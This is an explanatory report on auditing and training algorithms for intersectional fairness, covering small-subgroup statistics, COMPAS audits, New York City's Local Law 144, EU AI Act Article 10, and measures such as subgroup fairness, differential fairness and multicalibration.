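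Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how bad the results for a small group have to be before a test can detect discrimination. If a program rejects half of all applicants, at least nine people in a group of ten must be rejected. If it rejects 90% of applicants, which is common for popular jobs, the group must have at least 35 members, and in a group of 35 all of them must be rejected. In a smaller group, the test can't rule out chance even if everyone is rejected. Twenty people who each have a 90% chance of rejection will all be rejected about 12% of the time, compared with about 2.5% for 35 people. So if a company turned down all 30 of the Black women who applied for such a job, this test couldn't show that it had discriminated against them.

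Groups shrink quickly as characteristics are added. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) counted the people in a well-known set of US census records. The smaller gender group had 9,216 people. Dividing people by both gender and whether they were American or foreign left 963 in the smallest subgroup, and adding race left five.

Correcting for the number of tests makes detection harder still. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, the researchers trained ordinary models on two public datasets and looked for subgroups with significantly unequal error rates. One dataset came from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The other, German Credit, has records of 1,000 borrowers. After the correction, an average of about 27 gaps were significant in the COMPAS data, compared with 0.3 in German Credit, where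 31 subgroups were tested. With so few people in each German Credit subgroup, the test would miss all but enormous gaps, so the low average is not good evidence that error rates were equal.

An audit can avoid this misunderstanding by stating the smallest gap it could have detected. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict disease, does so. The gap between age groups was 0.113, on a measure where zero means equal treatment, and it wasn't significant for any of 16 diseases. But the audit could have detected only a gap of 0.329 or more, so age could still matter a good deal. The largest gap, 0.703, was between combinations of race and insurance type. The researchers had planned significance tests only for single characteristics, and they declined to present this gap as a finding.

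### Pooling subgroups or searching for the worst one

When a subgroup is small, researchers can borrow information from larger ones. Foulds and colleagues did this with a Bayesian model, which starts with an initial estimate for each subgroup, based on the separate effects of gender, race and nationality, and updates it as data come in. The more people a subgroup has, the more its own results count.

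As a simplified example, suppose the separate effects predict a selection rate of 40% for Black women, and this prediction counts as much as 20 real applicants. If an employer then selects one Black woman out of ten, the estimate is nine out of 30, or 30%. If the employer selects 20 out of 200, the estimate is 28 out of 220, or about 13%, close to the observed 10%. This keeps an auditor from drawing too strong a conclusion from ten people. In Foulds and colleagues' experiments, such a model predicted new census records better than the raw subgroup rates did, and the improvement was larger when they used only a tenth of the data.

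But the method is weakest for very small subgroups, which is where an auditor looks for interactions. For these subgroups, it mostly returns the additive prediction, whatever happened to the people in them. MAIHDA, a related method from public health research, also starts from the additive prediction and estimates how far each subgroup departs from it. When Rahul and colleagues ran MAIHDA on 30 rounded datasets with no planted interactions, it falsely detected interactions in 29. Pooling is a good way to estimate rates for many subgroups at once, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it alone to decide which interactions are real.

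*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2026) describes a method for finding the subgroup with the strongest evidence of bias. The auditor first chooses a protected group, such as Black defendants, and a fairness measure, such as the false-positive rate. A statistical model then uses similar defendants of other races to estimate how the audited tool would have treated each Black defendant if that person had not been Black. A program searches for the subgroup of Black defendants whose actual treatment differs most from this estimate. There are too many possible subgroups to check them all, so the program finds the best set of values for one attribute at a time and repeats this from many random starting points. Finally, it runs the same search on data constructed to have no bias, to measure how extreme a result could arise by chance.

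Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly labelled 42% of Black people and 20% of others as high-risk, according to Boxer and colleagues' 2023 preprint. The search singled out Black men, for whom the rate was 44%, against 19% for other men. The gap is 25 points among men and 22 overall, so most of the problem is a difference by race that a single-attribute test would find. The search also doesn't test for an interaction. It compares Black defendants with similar people of other races, not with the sum of the separate effects of race and sex, so it could still report a significant result if COMPAS were equally biased against Black women and Black men.

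The worst-treated subgroup also depends on the fairness measure. When Boxer and colleagues compared how often defendants labelled high-risk reoffended, they found no significant bias against Black defendants. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) used a similar measure on the same data and found the lowest rates among white women. A high-risk label was therefore least reliable for some white women. But Black men who didn't reoffend were much more likely than other men to receive that label. These results reflect the conflict between fairness measures described in the first section, and no search method can settle which measure matters more.

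Boxer and colleagues' 2026 paper also reports a statistically significant intersectional bias in a model trained on German Credit, the dataset in which *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* found almost nothing. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Their results may differ partly because a search can merge several age bands or job types into one larger subgroup, whereas an audit with a fixed list has to test each small subgroup separately.

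Searching seems to be good at finding bias that affects only part of a protected group. Boxer and colleagues planted biases in 100 artificial datasets based on COMPAS, and their program located the affected subgroup more accurately than two rival auditing programs, which come from methods for training fairer models. When the bias affected the whole protected group, the rivals did about as well. But the search returns only the most suspicious subgroup, so an auditor who wants to know how everyone else fares still needs a method like pooling.

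### Disadvantages that only add up

The main objection to treating interaction as the test of intersectional bias is that a person who loses a job because of two separate penalties is harmed just as much if the penalties don't interact.

Kanubala and Valera disagree in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (2025). They distinguish multiple discrimination, in which each characteristic has its own effect and the effects add up, from intersectional discrimination, in which the harm comes from the combination. They simulated loan decisions with each kind of bias and found that existing measures of intersectional fairness respond more strongly to additive bias than to interactions. They think these measures need replacing because the measures don't detect what legal scholars mean by intersectionality.

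Inseparable effects are easy to confuse with separate ones, even for experts. As an example of inseparable effects, Kanubala and Valera cite an experiment in which employers invited women with Turkish names to fewer interviews than women with German names, and women with Turkish names and headscarves to fewer still. But separate penalties for the name and the headscarf could produce the same results. To distinguish between the two explanations, the experiment would also need to include women with German names and headscarves.

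The distinction matters legally because, as Kanubala and Valera point out, someone who suffers additive discrimination can complain about each characteristic separately. A program that deducts points for being a woman and further points for being Black treats people worse because of sex and because of race, and either can be unlawful by itself. But separate complaints don't always work. In the "small penalties" example from the first section, the program passes the four-fifths rule when sex and race are tested separately, although the impact ratio for Black women fails it.

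Knowing whether two identities interact still helps the developer fix the program. If the separate penalties only add up, removing them is enough, but if the identities interact, the developer has to work on the subgroup directly.

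## New York City's audit law and the EU's design rules

New York City requires a much simpler subgroup test than the ones in the previous section, but the test is compulsory. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers can't use an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The European Union's AI Act relies more on prevention. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to look for and address bias in their data before they put the system on the market. The city began enforcing its law in July 2023, and researchers have since studied how employers responded. The EU's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

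### What New York employers must do

The employer or employment agency that uses the tool must make sure it is audited, even if the vendor arranges the audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either.

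The employer must then post a summary on the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, but it doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. The law does not mention combinations of these, but the rules in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) require auditors to calculate impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for all 14 combinations of sex and racial or ethnic group. The 1978 federal guidelines don't call for ratios for the combinations.

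### A calculation from the city's rules

The rules include an invented example with 2,571 applicants. Among the 14 combined groups, white men have the highest selection rate, with 215 of 412 selected, or 52.2%. The tool selects seven of the 17 Native American women, or 41.2%. Their impact ratio is 41.2% divided by 52.2%, or 0.79. The table shows this result and some of the others.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Compared with | Impact ratio |
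|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | Men | 0.98 |
| Native Americans | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | White applicants | 0.85 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | White men | 0.79 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | White men | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | White men | 0.81 |

In the example, only Native American women fall below the four-fifths threshold, and neither single-attribute test would reveal this. But if the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90.

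An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, partly because such small groups give unreliable results. Native American women make up 0.7% of the data in the city's example, so their impact ratio, the only failing one, does not have to appear in the published table. The employer still has to publish the auditor's reason for excluding a group, along with the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

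A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small to include. In an audit of 200,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 3,900 people, even though its selection rate would have a margin of error of less than two percentage points. In the rules' second example, with 168 applicants, a group of four is large enough to include, even though one person changes its selection rate by 25 percentage points.

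The city's first example also contains a mistake. The table by race gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50% and an impact ratio of 0.97. But the table by race and sex gives rates of 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women, and the overall rate must fall between them. Adding up the men and women gives 172 selected out of 395, or 43.5%, which makes the ratio 0.84. Readers can detect the mistake only because the rules also require counts for the combined groups.

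If a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median for all applicants. This is not very informative if the employer interviews only the top 5%, because two groups could each have half their members above the median while one of them made up the entire top 5%.

The auditor normally uses records of real applicants. These may come from several employers and many kinds of job, so a disparity within one job can disappear in the total. Applicants whose sex or race is unknown (250 people in the city's example) don't count towards the ratios, and the auditor may not guess the missing information. If there are too few real records, the auditor can use test data. The department has set no standards for test data beyond requiring an explanation of where they came from.

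### After a bad result

Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 for Black women and keep using the tool. The fines are for using a tool without an audit, failing to publish the results, or failing to give notice. They are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation.

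Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the department refers complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The audit law therefore works mainly through publicity. Applicants might avoid an employer with poor audit results, and employers might choose fairer tools because they fear lawsuits or federal investigations.

The threat of a federal investigation has weakened since the Justice Department rejected the EEOC's reading of Title VII's disparate impact provisions in June 2026. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends those provisions as a way to hold employers accountable for automated screening. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to these tools. Applicants can still bring their own lawsuits, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case have done.

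### Searching for the audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information a job seeker could find. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked everything the students found and wrote to the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

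The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Eleven employers had both. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted reports and 12 had posted notices. The count of notices may be too low, because the students couldn't see notices that employers sent only to people who applied. The share with audit reports may be too high for employers in general, because the list included companies whose reports the researchers had already found in a pilot search.

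The employers in the 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and many that did may not have needed an audit. The rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two companies buy the same program to score résumés, and one interviews the applicants with the highest scores while the other gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, only the first needs an audit. Applicants cannot tell which way a company uses the score.

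Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The lack of a report is not evidence of a violation, because outsiders can't tell whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs in order to comply with the law, so its lack of a report was legal.

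The researchers collected 13 different audit reports that employers had published, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed its report before the search began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers have a good reason to hide bad results, since an applicant's lawyer could use them in court. Wright and colleagues can't prove that selective publication explains the high ratios, but it seems more likely than nearly all the tools being fair.

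Under the 2% rule, the reports also left out 20% of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Readers therefore learn least about groups like the Native American women in the city's example.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the department enforced the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. Some companies may account for more than one instance, and none is a proven violation, but the size of the difference suggests that the department's checks were not very thorough.

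DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". The department also handled complaints badly. It had particular trouble spotting violations by employers who neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is a serious weakness in a system that depends on complaints, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

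The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Local Law 144 and its rules remain in force, and the department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no changes to the rules on hiring tools for the year to June 2027.

Enforcement may become stricter even so. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a more aggressive department with a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use and notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The department could use subpoenas to find out how much weight employers give to a tool's scores, which Wright and colleagues couldn't determine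 from outside. But much of the department's recent work concerns prices and subscriptions, so hiring tools may not get the same attention.

### What Article 10 requires of developers

New York regulates employers partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. The EU can regulate any developer that sells in its market. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

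Article 10 requires developers to keep track of where the data they use to train and test these systems came from, what the data are supposed to measure and what is missing. They must examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom customers will use the system and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

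Representative data alone wouldn't prevent much discrimination. A company could train a hiring program on an accurate record of every applicant in the past ten years, and the program would learn whatever prejudices the company's recruiters had. The duty to examine the data for bias is meant to detect this. If the developer found that recruiters had rejected older women with good qualifications, it would have to do something about those records or their effect on the program.

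Unlike the New York law, Article 10 requires developers to act when they find a problem. But it doesn't name a fairness measure or set a maximum gap between groups, so two developers could examine the same data, choose different measures and disagree about whether anything needed fixing.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

Developers need data on race to check for racial bias, but EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on racial or ethnic origin without a specific justification. The same restriction covers religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics that the law treats as sensitive.

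Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary, meaning that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. Developers must record why they needed the sensitive data, limit and record who has access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use them. The EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 that the test of strict necessity should stay.

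Sex, age and income are not on the list of sensitive data. A developer can therefore compare older women with younger men under the ordinary rules for personal data, but needs the exception to compare Black women with white women. Before using the exception, the developer might have to try a counterfactual audit with invented applicants. That test would often be too weak, because names and other obvious clues accounted for little of the gaps between real applicants in Gaebler and colleagues' study.

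### Whether combinations count

Article 10 does not mention combinations of characteristics. It refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, but this leaves unclear whether combinations are covered, because the EU's highest court has taken a position much like the Missouri judge's in *DeGraffenreid*.

In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), a retired lecturer wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. The pension scheme required couples to have married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. Ireland didn't recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was already over 60, so gay men of his age could never have met the condition. The Court of Justice found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation or age, and held that combining the two could not create a new category of discrimination when neither ground was enough by itself.

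Two arguments support reading Article 10 more broadly. First, it also covers harm to fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground", listing specific grounds only as examples. Second, data can hardly be representative of the people a system will assess if they include many women and many Black people but almost no Black women. EU lawmakers have also begun to address the gap that *Parris* left. A 2023 directive defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected characteristic, but the directive is mainly about equal pay.

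A cautious developer would therefore test combinations of characteristics. A developer that tested each characteristic separately could still argue that it had complied with the EU rules, but a New York auditor who did the same would clearly have broken the city's rules.

### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. There is no evidence yet of what Article 10 achieves. Some developers have probably started preparing, but a change they make now could also be a response to customers, lawsuits or bad publicity.

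Evidence may arrive slowly even after 2027, because most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their developers change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are not exempt, but they have a later deadline.

### Arguments over the two approaches

The case for compulsory audits is that they measure what happened to real applicants. A developer can follow every step of Article 10 and still produce a tool that rejects too many Black women, perhaps because an employer's applicants differ from the people in the training data. Anyone who knew where to look could see this in a published table. The calculations are also simple enough for readers to catch errors, such as the mistake in the city's own example.

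The case for design rules is that the developer can correct a fault for every customer at once, before anyone loses a job. A New York employer whose tool does badly in an audit can complain to the vendor or stop using it, but usually can't retrain it. EU regulators will also be able to impose much larger fines, up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum in New York at $547,500 a year.

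Employers' objections to both laws are mostly about scope and uncertainty. In the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a consultant complained that the law might cover "virtually any test". A narrow definition addresses that complaint but lets employers escape the law by giving the score slightly less weight. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) raised similar objections to new AI bills in New York on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, arguing that companies can't estimate the cost of complying with standards that don't exist yet. European companies had the same problem with the AI Act because the technical standards meant to explain its duties were late. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of these companies, including Airbus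 and ASML, asked for a two-year pause.

Civil society groups object that both laws leave too much to the companies. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the study by Wright and colleagues, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits. The students often failed to find a report after clicking through well over a dozen pages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell audits, lists the choice of demographic groups and the reliability of the data among the issues other cities should address before copying the law.

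In Europe, more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 as a retreat from existing protections. Another weakness of the design rules, separate from their postponement, is that developers of hiring systems will assess their own compliance, without an independent auditor. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, but they don't have to publish their bias tests, so researchers won't be able to search websites for them as the Cornell students did in New York.

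## Training classifiers to be fair to every subgroup

Article 10 requires developers to reduce bias but doesn't specify a measure of fairness, so a developer who wants to protect every intersectional subgroup has to choose one. Since 2017 computer scientists have proposed several measures, along with algorithms that build them into classifiers. A classifier is a program that sorts people into categories such as "interview" and "reject". The most influential measures are subgroup fairness, differential fairness and multicalibration. They guard against different harms, and a classifier can satisfy one while doing badly on another.

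### Subgroup fairness

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns, Neel and colleagues set out to exclude classifiers like the one in the first section's four-group example, which treats each sex and each race alike but not their combinations. They couldn't simply demand equal treatment for every possible group. Any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group made up of everyone it misjudges, and nobody could identify those people beforehand. The developer therefore specifies a family of subgroups based on protected characteristics, such as all combinations of race, sex and age band. The unfairness to each subgroup is the product of two numbers:

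unfairness = subgroup's share of the population × gap between the subgroup's rate and the overall rate

The rate can be the selection rate or the false-positive rate. For false positives, the share includes only subgroup members whom the classifier shouldn't flag. The classifier passes if no subgroup's unfairness exceeds a limit the developer chooses. With a limit of 0.005, the selection rate can differ from the overall rate by up to five percentage points for a subgroup that makes up 10% of the population, and by up to 50 points for one that makes up 1%.

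The training procedure is a game between two programs, a learner and an auditor:

1. The learner trains a classifier for accuracy alone.
2. The auditor searches the family for the subgroup with the highest unfairness.
3. The learner trains another classifier, with a penalty for unequal treatment of every subgroup the auditor has found so far.
4. The auditor searches again, this time judging the average of all the classifiers, and the two programs repeat the last two steps until no subgroup exceeds the limit.

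The result is a collection of classifiers, and the system picks one at random for each decision. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers, which would be hard to explain to the rejected applicant.

The repetition is necessary because correcting for one subgroup can harm another. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tracks this process in a classifier that predicts which American communities have a lot of violent crime. At first, the classifier wrongly flagged majority-white communities too often. By the seventh round it was doing this to majority-Black communities instead, and by the thirteenth to majority-white communities again. After 1,301 rounds, the unfairness was below 0.0028 for every subgroup the researchers checked.

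Thirty yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a billion combinations, too many for an auditor to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is essentially as hard as the well-known learning-theory problem of finding a rule that predicts labels better than guessing when no rule predicts them perfectly. If a classifier rarely selects Black women, knowing that someone is a Black woman helps to predict its decision. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions from race, sex and age picks out people whom the classifier treats differently. Under assumptions that were standard at the time, no algorithm can solve either problem quickly on all data. The researchers instead used ordinary regression, which is fast but can miss the worst-treated subgroup, so the true unfairness may be greater than what it finds.

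### Are single-attribute constraints enough?

The 2018 experiments compared the full procedure with a simpler approach, equalising false-positive rates for one characteristic at a time, on four public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected characteristics | Did single-attribute constraints protect subgroups too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | High violent crime | Racial make-up | Only partly |
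| Law School | 2,053 students | Passing the bar exam | Race, income, age, gender | Almost completely |
| Adult | 2,021 people | Income of at least $50,000 | Age, race, gender | Only partly |
| Student | 396 students | Course performance | Age, gender, relationships, alcohol use | No consistent effect |

On the Communities and Crime data, the full procedure reduced the highest unfairness from 0.026 to below 0.005. For a subgroup containing a tenth of the communities, that would mean a gap shrinking from 26 percentage points to less than five. The error rate rose from 12% to 16%, which is a third more mistakes, though Kearns and colleagues describe the losses of accuracy as mild. On the Student data, the procedure removed all the unfairness it could find and added only two points to the error rate.

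The game is guaranteed to converge if both programs search perfectly, but they search using regression, which is imperfect. On the Adult data, the game was still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds. The researchers also measured all their results on the training data. In theory, the guarantee extends to new people from the same population if there is enough data, but the student dataset is very small, with only 396 students.

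### Differential fairness and small subgroups

Weighting by size makes statistical sense because a rate based on a handful of people is unreliable. But it leaves the smallest subgroups with almost no protection. In New York City's official example, Native American women were 17 of 2,571 applicants. If the tool had rejected all 17, the weighted unfairness to them would have been only about 0.003, within a limit of 0.005.

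In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) objected to this weighting by group size because discrimination often falls on minorities. Their alternative, differential fairness, compares subgroups regardless of size. Its measure, ε (epsilon), is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two subgroups' chances of the same outcome. An ε of zero means that all subgroups have equal chances, and 0.22 corresponds to the four-fifths rule.

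Unlike the four-fifths rule, the definition covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. In one of the paper's examples, a university admits 81 of 87 applicants from one combination of race and gender (93%) and 55 of 80 from another (69%). The impact ratio is 0.74, moderately below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. But the university rejects 7% of the first group and 31% of the second, a rate 4.5 times as high, so ε is 1.51.

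A classifier that meets a given ε for every combination of characteristics also meets it for each characteristic separately. Women's overall selection rate is an average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, so it can't lie outside their range. The developer therefore needs to check only the most detailed subgroups. Kearns and colleagues' measure doesn't have this property, so a developer using it has to check broader groups as well.

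Differential fairness also relies on a stronger assumption about society, which is that differences between groups in test scores or repayment mostly result from unfair conditions that a classifier should not reproduce. Someone who thinks some of these differences are legitimate would not want equal rates across subgroups. For cases like university admissions, where one group may apply to more competitive departments, Foulds and colleagues offer a version that compares subgroups only within each department.

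They trained a classifier with a penalty for exceeding a chosen ε and tested this method on the Adult census data and on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset from the section on interactions. The table compares ordinary training with the strictest setting, where the target ε is zero. I have converted ε back into ratios.

| Measure | Adult, ordinary | Adult, fair | COMPAS, ordinary | COMPAS, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
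| Accuracy | 83.9% | 81.1% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Largest ratio in predicted probabilities | 5.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Largest ratio in yes-or-no decisions | 8.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

On the Adult dataset, the predicted probabilities became much more equal, but one subgroup was still five times as likely as another to get the same decision. Subgroups with equal average probabilities can get different decisions because each decision depends on a cut-off. If everyone in one subgroup has a predicted probability of 40%, while half of another subgroup has 70% and half has 10%, both subgroups average 40%. But with a cut-off of 50%, the classifier selects nobody from the first subgroup and half of the second. A developer who checked only the probabilities would think the disparity was nearly gone.

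Small subgroups are just as hard to measure when a definition leaves out group size, because one decision can still change a tiny subgroup's rate and therefore ε.

### Multicalibration

Many systems produce a probability, such as a 70% chance that someone will repay a loan, and leave the decision to a lender. These probabilities are calibrated if about 70% of the people who receive that score repay. A model can be calibrated overall and still underestimate Black women's chances of repaying, as long as it overestimates someone else's. A model that gives every Black woman the group's average repayment rate is calibrated for Black women as a group, but it is unfair to those most likely to repay.

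*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration within every subgroup in a chosen family. The subgroups can overlap and can be defined by any recorded information. For example, one subgroup could be Black women with steady jobs.

The algorithm starts with any model and corrects it in a loop. Suppose the model gives 200 Black women a 60% chance of repaying, and 150 of them, or 75%, do repay. The algorithm raises all 200 predictions to 75%. Some of these women are also over age 60, so the change may worsen the calibration for older borrowers, and the algorithm has to check every subgroup again. Each correction reduces the squared error of the predictions, here by an average of 0.15², or 0.0225, for the 200 women. That error can't fall below zero, so the loop must end. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest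 of Them All* (2024) describes how the developer saves the corrections as a list and applies them in the same order to each new borrower.

Subgroup fairness and differential fairness usually make a classifier less accurate, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a classifier can be multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) adds the condition that the developer must accept a more complicated model.

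The guarantee applies to new people from the same population only if the subgroup is above a minimum size and there is enough data. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' formula, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of records needed by about 45, though this is a worst-case figure and fewer may be enough in practice. Adding subgroups to the family increases the number of records needed only slowly. Finding a badly calibrated subgroup can be as hard as the auditor's search in Kearns and colleagues' game.

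Multicalibration doesn't equalise false-positive rates, and its inventors argue that often it shouldn't. They imagine daily forecasts that give one city an 80% chance of rain and another 20%. If it then rains on eight days out of ten in the first city and two in the second, the forecasts were right. But on the days that turned out sunny, the first city's forecasts had larger errors, although nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. The comparison is less convincing for people because a low income, unlike rain, may result from past discrimination, and a multicalibrated lending model would reproduce the effect of that income on repayment.

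### Does multicalibration improve on ordinary training?

Ordinary training also rewards accurate probabilities, so it might produce multicalibrated models without any extra step. Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), using nine datasets with 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups in each, such as Black women or married people over 60. They ran the original multicalibration algorithm and a newer family of algorithms more than 45,000 times in total, with different settings. They also tried isotonic regression, an old method that adjusts all predictions without using subgroup information.

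The table shows the largest calibration error of any subgroup, where zero is perfect. MEPS is an American survey of medical spending. The multicalibration column gives the better result from the two kinds of algorithm.

| Model and data | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, MEPS | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.076 (not significantly better) |
| Naive Bayes, MEPS | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
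| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

On tabular data, the kind most lenders and welfare offices have, multicalibration rarely helped models that were already well calibrated. It helped crude models like naive Bayes a lot, but isotonic regression helped them nearly as much. The main exception was a set of mortgage applications, on which multicalibration reduced the worst error by 0.03 to 0.07. There, it also lowered a neural network's accuracy by about two points, because the developer has to hold back some of the training data for the corrections.

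The benefits were larger for images and text. The original algorithm reduced the worst subgroup's error in five of six experiments, sometimes by more than half. But the gains that Hansen and colleagues highlight came from images of tissue, Amazon reviews and online comments. The subgroups were groups such as reviews that mention books or comments that mention Muslims, so these gains are only indirect evidence about how a model would treat people. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), multicalibration did not change the results of ordinary training in one test on photographs of celebrities.

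Getting any benefit took a lot of tuning, and many settings made the worst subgroup's error larger. On MEPS, the best version of the original algorithm gave identical results whichever of six models it started from, probably because it had used all the data for corrections and none to train the model. Hansen and colleagues sensibly recommend trying isotonic regression first and then checking the subgroups.

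A newer algorithm from Meta requires less tuning. The developer lists characteristics, such as age and country, and the algorithm finds the badly calibrated combinations. It stops when another round of corrections would make predictions worse on data it has set aside. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta uses the algorithm in hundreds of models and that it beat Platt scaling, a simple calibration method, for 24 of 27 models in live tests. These results show that multicalibration can work on a very large scale. But the reported gains are mainly in overall performance, which doesn't show that any protected subgroup was treated better.

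### Levelling down

When a fairness measure only compares subgroups with one another, a developer can improve a model's score by making the model worse. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares two invented models by their true-positive rates, the share of qualified people each model accepts. The first accepts 50% of qualified people in the worst-off subgroup and 60% in the best-off. The second accepts 65% and 95%. Every subgroup does better under the second model, but differential fairness rates the first as fairer because 60 is 1.2 times 50, while 95 is almost 1.5 times 65.

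Comparing false-positive rates by their ratio can make a classifier look fairer when it has only become worse for everyone. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extended differential fairness to these rates using this ratio. If a fraud detector wrongly flags 10% of one subgroup and 20% of another, the ratio is 2. If the developer makes the detector worse, so that it wrongly flags 50% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.2. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this by comparing the shares of people whom the model correctly does not flag.

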